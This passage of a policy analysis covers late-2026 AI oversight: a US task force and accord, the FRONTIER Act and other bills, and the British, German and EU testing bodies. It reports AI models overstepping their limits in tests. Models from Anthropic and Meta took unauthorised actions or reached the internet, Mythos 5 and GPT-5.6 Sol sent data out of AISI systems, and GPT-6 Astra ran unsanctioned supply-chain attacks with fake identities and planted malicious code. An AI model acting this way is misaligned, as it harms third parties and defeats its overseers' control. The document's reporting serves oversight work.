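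Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell their own AI models, are not among the signatories. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, and Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5.

Existing law might give the promises a little force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and for more than two decades it has brought cases against firms that broke their published privacy promises. If a developer advertised that outside auditors checked its models when none did, the FTC might have a case. A case based on the accord alone would be harder to bring, because the FTC has to show that a false claim was likely to affect consumers' choices, and few people choose a chatbot because its developer signed a document at the White House.

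### A task force compared with an agency

Clayton has less authority over private companies in his new job than he had at the SEC. During his time there, the SEC had more than 4,000 staff and a budget of over $1.6 billion a year. Congress had given it the power to subpoena documents, write rules that bound every listed company, and seek fines in court. The task force's authority comes from a presidential announcement and its own charter. These allow it to direct federal officials, but not to require a private company to hand over a model or delay a release.

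A task force could still help agencies coordinate. In the Fable 5 episode, nobody has shown that the officials with the legal power consulted the testers first. A task force could require that consultation. It could also give companies a single answer when the Treasury, the Pentagon and Commerce would otherwise give different ones.

Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes the job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Clayton can't give orders to Hegseth or Bessent, since both are Cabinet secretaries with direct access to the President. But the task force reports to White House chief of staff Susie Wiles as well as to the President, so disputes can be escalated to either of them, which the June order did not provide for.

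The members also bring the powers of their own agencies. Ferguson can open an investigation, Hegseth can cancel a contract, and Bessent can impose sanctions on a foreign developer. A company that refuses a request from the task force therefore risks action by these agencies, even though the task force itself can't penalize it. Critics of the June order called the same informal pressure licensing, though fewer departments were involved in that case.

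### Who does the technical work

By early December, there was no public sign that the task force had hired technical staff. At its first meeting, it agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. Stan lists three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other uses that could be civilian or military, and "model control and accountability". The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account. Clayton told CNBC that they set up several committees (Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026)). Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run the working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for companies to report incidents.

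The three agencies from the June order are unevenly represented on the task force. Bessent represents the Treasury. The NSA has two superiors among the members, Hegseth and Clayton, because it belongs to both Hegseth's department and the intelligence community. Press accounts of the membership, which may be incomplete, do not mention Commerce or CISA's parent department, Homeland Security. The administration has not publicly explained how the task force's work fits with the June order.

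CAISI is linked to the task force through Cairncross, since three senior CAISI officials were due to move to the White House and report to him and Kratsios. Cairncross can therefore assign CAISI's experts to work on the accord, and some of them could contribute to the science advisers' report. The task force would gain competent help, but CAISI would have no vote, and a CAISI scientist who disagreed with the task force would have to object through one of the task force's working group leaders.

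Somebody has to define what a competent external audit of a frontier developer looks like. CAISI could do it, since it already writes guidance for other testers and nobody else seems to be doing the job. If CAISI doesn't, the companies will probably define it in their own standards meetings.

### Incident reports and the December deadlines

The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its four leaders sent all AI companies a message that week, warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action." One example of delay was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which had taken about two months to become public.

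Michael's reporting system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It may be the most valuable thing the task force does, because the June order has no equivalent. But companies will report promptly only if they trust whoever reads the reports, and Michael works for the department that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Pilots in the 1970s were similarly reluctant to report their mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports, removed the names and passed on the lessons. The regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. An AI version would need a similarly neutral collector and some protection for companies that come forward early.

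On 3 December the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. The companies are to hire their external safety auditors by the end of December. This is the accord's first dated commitment, so outsiders will be able to ask in January which companies have hired one.

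Four weeks is a short time to find a good auditor. Few firms can assess a frontier developer's controls, and some of them already work for the developers. Irregular, for example, ran the test in which Meta's model got onto the internet. An accounting firm in that position would have to consider whether it was independent enough to audit its client. A company in a hurry could meet the deadline by hiring whichever firm was available, and one that missed it would break no law, because the accord remains nonbinding.

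## Bills in Congress that would name a lead agency

A company that signed the September accord can ignore it without breaking a law, and a developer can decline testing under the June order. Several members of Congress have proposed to change this. Most of their bills would put the Commerce Department in charge. The main exception is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, which would give the role to the Energy Department.

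None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

### The proposals

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day, and Legisletter's tracking page for the bill (2025) showed no further action as of June 2026.

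In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft is dated 2 June, the day the President signed his order. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the 269-page draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would have written CAISI into law and had it certify the private organisations that audit developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

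Obernolte and Trahan followed in July with a narrower bill on frontier models, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan lists six sponsors, three from each party. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had been concerned about the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a narrower bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would require developers of designated models to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious ones, according to PYMNTS. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* puts the maximum penalty at $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a new offence. The bill would have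 addressed the delay between OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in May and its disclosure in July, but it wouldn't give anyone the job of testing models.

The bill that got furthest in committee is also the least ambitious. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) places the centre in NIST and names it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

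Supporters of that bill could also try to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. Congress often adds unrelated measures to the defence bill, and it created the post of National Cyber Director that way. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the 2027 defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

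| Proposal | Lead body | What it would do | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Compulsory government testing | Referred to a Senate committee, September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI | Make CAISI permanent; certify private auditors | Discussion draft, June 2026; the FRONTIER Act revised its rules for frontier models |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | Compulsory incident reports | Referred to a House committee, June 2026 |
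| Obernolte's CAISI bill (H.R. 9363) | CAISI | Make CAISI permanent; authorise funds | Approved by the House Science Committee, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Compulsory outside assessments; emergency orders | Referred to House committees, July 2026 |

On 19 November, three House members published an outline of a bill called the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

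### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties grow with its size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Size | Added duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
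| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish a safety framework; commission a yearly audit; report, normally every three months, on risks from models used in-house |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

The official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That is a mistake if training keeps getting more efficient, because only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computation.

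Private organisations would do the testing. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan listing its benchmarks and methods. The developer then chooses and hires one of the licensed assessors, and must give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Each report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold an unfavourable one. The assessor must also examine risks from models the developer uses only in-house, which the June order does not cover.

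The assessor judges whether the developer's precautions keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control. The precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

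This standard is more permissive than it sounds. Suppose an assessor values a model's benefits at $30 billion a year and sees a 5% chance that it will contribute to a $500 billion disaster that year. The expected loss is $25 billion, so the model passes a simple comparison of benefits and expected loss. Many people would not accept that risk, particularly if someone else received the benefits.

If the assessor finds the precautions inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe its fixes, and the assessor has another seven to say whether they are good enough. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary a report containing that opinion. A developer that fails to hire an assessor, give it access or file a report can be penalized up to $1 million a day. But the bill has no specific penalty for a developer that files everything on time and rejects the assessor's advice. It requires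 the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", though this may refer only to the assessors.

If the assessor sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The first order is provisional and lasts up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show the evidence and bears the burden of proof. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

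These would be the only means by which any official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The export control letter that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June would have been unenforceable if addressing such a risk was a substantial part of its purpose. Officials could still have cited another ground, such as Chinese access to Mythos.

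However, the bill might not have prevented the shutdown. A provisional order needs no technical assessment, and courts can't review it before the final order except on a constitutional claim. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so one provisional order would have covered their full length. A Secretary could also argue that almost any serious risk is an imminent catastrophic risk, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of disaster and an imminent one as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Anthropic would still have received the reasons for the order, and Congress would have received them within three days.

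### The missing office

The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. It would have the new Under Secretary license assessors, a job the June draft had assigned to CAISI. One advantage is that CAISI would still be unable to punish developers, which is partly why they give it models with the safeguards switched off. But the new Under Secretary would start without CAISI's testers, and the bill doesn't require the two offices to work together.

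*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this office, an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, in a single line of its definitions. That line doesn't require Senate confirmation. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as narrow, but the Under Secretary would have to complete three sets of regulations within 180 days. The bill provides no money for this work, and the registration fee it lets the Under Secretary charge large developers can only cover the cost of running the registry.

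A coalition organised around Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would only partly meet this demand. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each developer would choose the risk thresholds in its own. The coalition also wanted states to remain free to go further, but the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules.

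### How the Energy Department bill would work

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is about six pages long and much blunter. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but sets no minimum revenue. It applies as soon as a developer takes steps to start a training run, so it would cover models that a company keeps in-house. It also counts publishing a model's weights as a release, whereas the administration's August framework exempts open-weight models.

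Each developer would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over what the Secretary of Energy asks for, which can include the code, training data and weights. With the weights, testers could retrain a model to remove its learned refusals, which CAISI didn't do with GLM-5.2.

The department would run standardised classified tests, with attack teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. It would look for models that escape control, deceive their operators or threaten critical infrastructure. Where feasible, it would also arrange independent assessments by outsiders.

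After a bad result, the developer gets a report on the risks, and the department recommends ways to contain them. The developer can still release the model, because the bill doesn't require models to pass. It does ban releasing a model without taking part in the programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no deadline for the tests. The department might argue that a developer hasn't taken part until they are finished, which would make the bill work as a licensing system without any criteria for granting a licence.

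The bill makes more sense as a way for Congress to gather evidence. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include a new agency. The programme would also have to prepare options, including nationalisation, in case artificial superintelligence seems likely. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill provides no funding.

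Daniel Ho of Stanford University told lawmakers to add a system for reporting harm after a model is released, because testing beforehand "is important, but it is not enough", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill both include such a reporting system.

### The Energy Department's claim

The Department of Energy is a more natural choice for AI testing than its name suggests, because it also designs and maintains American nuclear weapons. Its 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill. Many of those at the weapons laboratories have security clearances. Contractors run all but one of the laboratories, so most of the scientists are not on the federal pay scale that makes AI engineers hard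 to hire.

The department also has some of the world's most powerful computers, including El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which simulates nuclear weapons. If Energy had a model's weights, it could run the model on classified machines instead of the developer's cloud service and ask it questions that the developer isn't cleared to see.

The Department of Energy has some experience testing AI models for nuclear risks. In 2024 Anthropic let the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for nuclear weapons, test a Claude model in a top-secret setting to see whether it would reveal nuclear secrets. The agency and Anthropic then built a classifier to recognise dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. The government couldn't share classified material with Anthropic, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so the government's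 experts wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level the company could use. Anthropic then made up conversations to train and test the classifier. In early tests it distinguished dangerous conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy.

This is a good solution when a developer can't act on a finding because it is classified, and the NSA could copy the approach. It probably works best in a field like nuclear weapons, where the dangerous topics are few and change slowly. A stable list of warning signs would be harder to write for hacking.

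The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has no rules on how to store model weights, yet a collection of every leading developer's weights would be one of the world's most valuable targets for hackers. In July 2025, hackers got into the network of the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. The department said few systems were affected.

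Without new money, AI testing would compete with weapons and science work for the laboratories' staff and computers. The 2024 bill would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years for a broad AI programme that included risk evaluation, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), but the bill lapsed.

### What a statute changes

The President can assign work to departments by executive order but can't fund it or put new duties on private companies unless a law authorizes it. The next president can also cancel the order. President Trump revoked the Biden order that led to the AI Safety Institute on his first day back in office. The institute still exists as CAISI, but with different instructions.

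A statute is harder to undo, but it doesn't guarantee funding. Obernolte's CAISI bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, double the maximum Congress allowed the centre for 2026, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The Institute for Progress thought CAISI needed at least $84 million a year. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient". He offered one amendment for $100 million and another to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both. He told the committee that nobody yet knew the right figures.

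The most important change would be compulsory access. A developer can now refuse to sign a testing agreement, or end one if it dislikes the results. Both detailed bills would make refusal expensive, though a fine of $1 million a day would hurt a small developer much more than one with $17 billion in quarterly revenue.

A statute can also let a company challenge a decision in court and require officials to explain themselves to Congress. The FRONTIER Act does both, and its reports to Congress must be unclassified as far as practicable. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill requires an annual plan for Congress but has no appeal procedure. A law establishing CAISI inside NIST would make it harder for the White House to absorb the centre, but it might not stop officials from asking its staff for informal reports.

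### OpenAI's choice of overseer

OpenAI proposed strengthening CAISI in June 2026, the same month it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI has obvious reasons to prefer CAISI, because it has worked with the centre's staff since 2024 and the centre can't fine it or stop a release. The alternatives that month were a secret NSA benchmark and improvised requests from the White House.

OpenAI's interest in the proposal doesn't make it wrong. The public also gains from competent testers and predictable rules, and CAISI was short of money and authority before OpenAI began supporting it. The company's interests and the public's diverge when the overseer has to stop a company from doing what it wants. A company can sincerely want better tests and still prefer that they come from an office that only gives advice. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create a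 new agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. Such an agency would be a much stronger overseer than even a well-funded testing centre.

Congress can use a developer's knowledge of testing without letting the developer choose who tests its models. It should be more careful with industry advice on penalties, on who pays the assessors, and on how far federal law overrides state law, because those choices determine how much a bad test result can cost the company.

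### A new agency and the nuclear precedent

The case for a new agency begins with the existing departments' conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department promotes American business. The Energy Department is using AI for its own research, and in December 2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to work on its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. As lead agency, it would be testing its partners' products.

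Congress has dealt with this conflict before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a civilian nuclear power industry and to keep it safe. In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 45,000 people, far more than an earlier study had found. The commission didn't release the work until 1973, under pressure from a freedom of information request.

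In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission tried to fix the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power by separating its regulatory staff from the staff who developed reactors, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. Similarly, the Commerce Department staff who test AI models and those who promote the AI industry answer to one Secretary.

In October 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another new agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977, took over research, development and weapons. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would therefore give AI safety testing to the department that inherited the old commission's role of promoting nuclear technology.

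The regulator still had problems after the split. A presidential commission found after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new agency. More recently, critics have complained that the agency is too restrictive, and in 2024 Congress told it to regulate more efficiently so that it would not hold back nuclear power unnecessarily. The same faults would be worse in an AI agency, because frontier models become obsolete much faster than reactors.

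A new agency would also be less independent than the nuclear regulator was in 1975. President Trump dismissed one of the nuclear regulator's commissioners in June 2025, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has since confirmed his power to do so. But the ruling doesn't affect the other benefit of the 1974 split, which was a regulator that didn't also have to promote nuclear power. Congress could still separate regulation from promotion for AI. An earlier Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

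The usual objection to a new agency is that it would take years to build. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened 100 days after President Ford signed the law creating it, but it inherited a working staff and a set of rules, while CAISI has about 30 people to transfer to a new agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a closer comparison. It took a year to open after Congress created it in July 2010, even with guaranteed funding and staff from other regulators, and the Senate didn't confirm its first director until 2013.

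An existing department might not be much faster. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, its rules on assessors would be due at the end of June. If the Under Secretary licensed the first assessor three months later, today's very large developers would have until the autumn of 2028 to hire one. Some parts of the bill would apply at once, including the emergency powers, the duty to publish a report with each new model and the limits on state law. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up its programme, a short deadline that may be unrealistic without funding.

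Congress could have CAISI and the Energy Department do the testing while it builds a new agency, with compulsory access from the start. That would cost more at first, and the departments might resist giving up the work later. But waiting also has drawbacks. If Congress had acted on Altman's suggestion in 2023, and the new agency had taken as long to open as the consumer bureau did, it would have been operating for about two years before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

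## Britain's AI Security Institute, and the German and European Union alternatives

Britain set up a testing body quickly by doing so without a law. In 2023 the government created a taskforce on frontier AI inside its new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That November, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, many of which had British help.

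### A research body inside a ministry

The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry, so its director works for the Technology Secretary. The ministry already ran British AI policy. It was also a more natural employer for academics and engineers than a spy agency, because researchers there can publish and talk freely to AI companies.

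AISI took its present name in February 2025, when the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. The same day, the ministry announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Like the US Commerce Department, the ministry courts AI companies while its own staff look for faults in their products.

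AISI relies on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, for knowledge of real attackers. The NCSC advises on AISI's hardest hacking tests, and Adam Beaumont, who directed AISI in 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. In practice, this is close to the split in President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which also had a civilian office deal with the developers.

AISI can't block a release or demand to see a model because Parliament has never given it any power over developers. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had passed no such law. AISI isn't asking for one. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes AISI's role as contributing expertise and adds that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". As with CAISI, having no power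 to punish developers helps AISI get access to their models.

### Three simulated networks

AISI measures hacking ability partly with "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. The 32-step attack that Mythos Preview completed in April took place on a range called The Last Ones. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office part of that network, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems. The model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), so an attacker who used more tokens might have got further.

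In mid-May, soon after that failure, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It completed both ranges (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), so AISI needed a harder test.

AISI built Zero Energy, a hacking test, in consultation with the NCSC. Designers of hacking tests usually plant a weakness and check whether the model finds it. For Zero Energy, AISI tried to build a secure company network with no deliberate way in, listed the likely threats and had the design reviewed, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A model that succeeds has found a mistake that the designers and reviewers missed, which is much closer to what a real attacker does. The drawback is that when every model fails, nobody can tell whether the models are too weak or the network has no way in.

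AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that OpenAI's two newest models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, never did.

| Range | Model | Month of publication | Runs that reached the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
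| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Twelve runs are enough to show this wasn't luck. A model with a 75% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

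The result has limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same help. No security team was watching the network. Thesis9 also notes that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. This matters more than it would on an ordinary range because Zero Energy was meant to have no easy way in.

### A test of unauthorised behaviour

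A hacking test measures what a model can do when told to attack. AISI also wanted to know whether a model would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack. AISI had learned from its own mistake that this was important.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. This led to the discovery of the unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, in which the agents had internet access, Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported.

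AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened its security. NCSC staff helped, and by 1 October AISI could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A civilian tester without a security agency to help it would probably have taken longer.

AISI ran its next test without the real internet. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model cyber exercises in which another language model simulated the responses of websites and computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, without permission, attacked software that its real targets depended on. It invented false identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It also took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026)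 puts the rate of supply-chain attacks at 29.2% in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

The 29.2% figure is best used to compare models, and by that comparison the newer model was worse. It does not predict how often the model will attack someone in real tasks, because the exercises involved hacking and AISI had again turned off the classifiers meant to stop such behaviour.

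### What the tests changed

The clearest changes to AI products have come from AISI's tests of safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic said that AISI and CAISI testers had found a general method of getting past its safeguards, and that it had restructured the safeguards instead of just blocking that method. OpenAI said the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

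No developer is publicly known to have cancelled a release because of AISI's findings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the test of unauthorised behaviour. AISI seems to influence companies only on faults they can repair without cancelling a launch.

Ministers reacted quickly to the Mythos Preview results, but the test made existing policy more urgent rather than producing new policy. On 15 April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis cited the test in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter telling business leaders to discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting. The letter mostly recommended old steps, such as updating software and keeping backups. A bill on the security of critical services was already going through Parliament.

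The letter also shows how a test result can change as officials report it. The two ministers wrote that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously. AISI's published trend covers only the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete in one set of tests. The ministers called Mythos "substantially more capable" at attacking than earlier models. A week later the communications regulator Ofcom, writing to operators of essential services, cited the same evaluation but called the model "incrementally more capable". Because AISI had published its figures, anyone who received both letters could check these descriptions against them.

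The test probably had more effect on policy abroad. Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

### Germany's institute

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council, which the Chancellor chairs, approved an AI Safety and Security Institute modelled on Britain's. The next day Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger said the institute should quickly test new models such as Claude Mythos and advise the government, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. On 12 June, American export controls cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models.

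*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the plan. The ministries for digital affairs and the interior set up the institute together. It began as a "virtual" body using staff and resources from two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security, Germany's cybersecurity agency, covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety. This first unit was already working in early August, and on 31 August the government announced that the institute would be in Berlin.

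The German institute's job is to assess what advanced models mean for the country, including the opportunities, to pass security findings to businesses and civil society, and to work with foreign institutes on common standards. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. The digital ministry has since promised a second phase with a wider remit, and outside proposals would extend the remit to biological and nuclear weapons and loss of control over AI.

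Much remained undecided at the end of August, including the permanent legal form and the site for the second phase. The state of Saarland, which had offered help with the rent, still hoped to be chosen as the site. Pralle and colleagues favour a state-owned company, which could hire staff and move money between projects more freely than an ordinary agency.

Pralle and colleagues also see a more serious difficulty: the government calls the institute non-regulatory, but both of its parent agencies have enforcement powers. One of them, the Federal Network Agency, is the centre of Germany's enforcement of the EU's AI Act. If a developer lent the institute an unreleased model, the agency could use what it learned to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute give its parent agencies only general findings that don't concern a particular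 company. That would protect the institute's access to models, but the rule would be awkward because the institute is made up of those agencies' own staff.

Germany committed itself to supporting such institutes in May 2024, more than two years before the council's decision. The delay has also had a drawback, because until Germany's own institute can test models, the country will know mainly what Britain and other partners choose to share about them.

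### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office in Brussels, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees the developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The British and German institutes have no such law. The developers' obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could only enforce them from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

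The EU AI Act requires every developer to document its models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

The AI Office would normally start by asking the company for documents. If those don't settle the matter, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it through the developer's online service or by examining the source code. The Commission can then order the company to fix the problem. As a last resort, it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, a power RANE (2026) also lists. These rules apply wherever the company has its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to supply information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

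Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used these powers to fine a developer or order a model off the market. It may have taken less visible steps, since it can ask a company for documents without announcing it. The Commission had also held the powers for only four months, which is little time to finish a major case.

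The AI Office gets technical expertise from several sources. It has its own technical staff, though critics think it has too few. The Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. The office has also sought contractors to build tests for particular risks. This is a sensible way to start, but a regulator that hires others to do the testing still needs staff who can judge the work.

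The Act doesn't require approval before release, so the AI Office is less like a drug regulator than its powers suggest. A developer can launch a dangerous model in Europe, and the office then has to build its case. The planned delay to other parts of the Act doesn't touch the powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Act also leaves national security to the member states. Its definition of systemic risk concerns harm to the EU market as a whole, so a model could endanger one country's power grid or army without falling clearly within the AI Office's remit. This is a good reason for Germany to have its own testers, as Pralle and colleagues argue.

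### The five tests

The table compares the three bodies with the American arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Test | Britain's AISI | German institute | EU AI Office | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical expertise | Strong, with help from the NCSC | Borrowed from two agencies | Own staff, outside scientists and contractors | Strong, but split between CAISI and the NSA |
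| Legal authority | None | None of its own | Access, corrective orders, withdrawal and fines | No power to require tests; export controls can cut off foreign users |
| Independence | Inside a ministry that courts AI companies | Staffed by two agencies with enforcement powers | Outside any American control, but exposed to trade disputes | Close to the White House |
| Openness | Publishes tests of named American models | Plans to share security findings | Courts can review its decisions; much evidence is confidential | CAISI's public reports are on Chinese models; the NSA's benchmark is classified |
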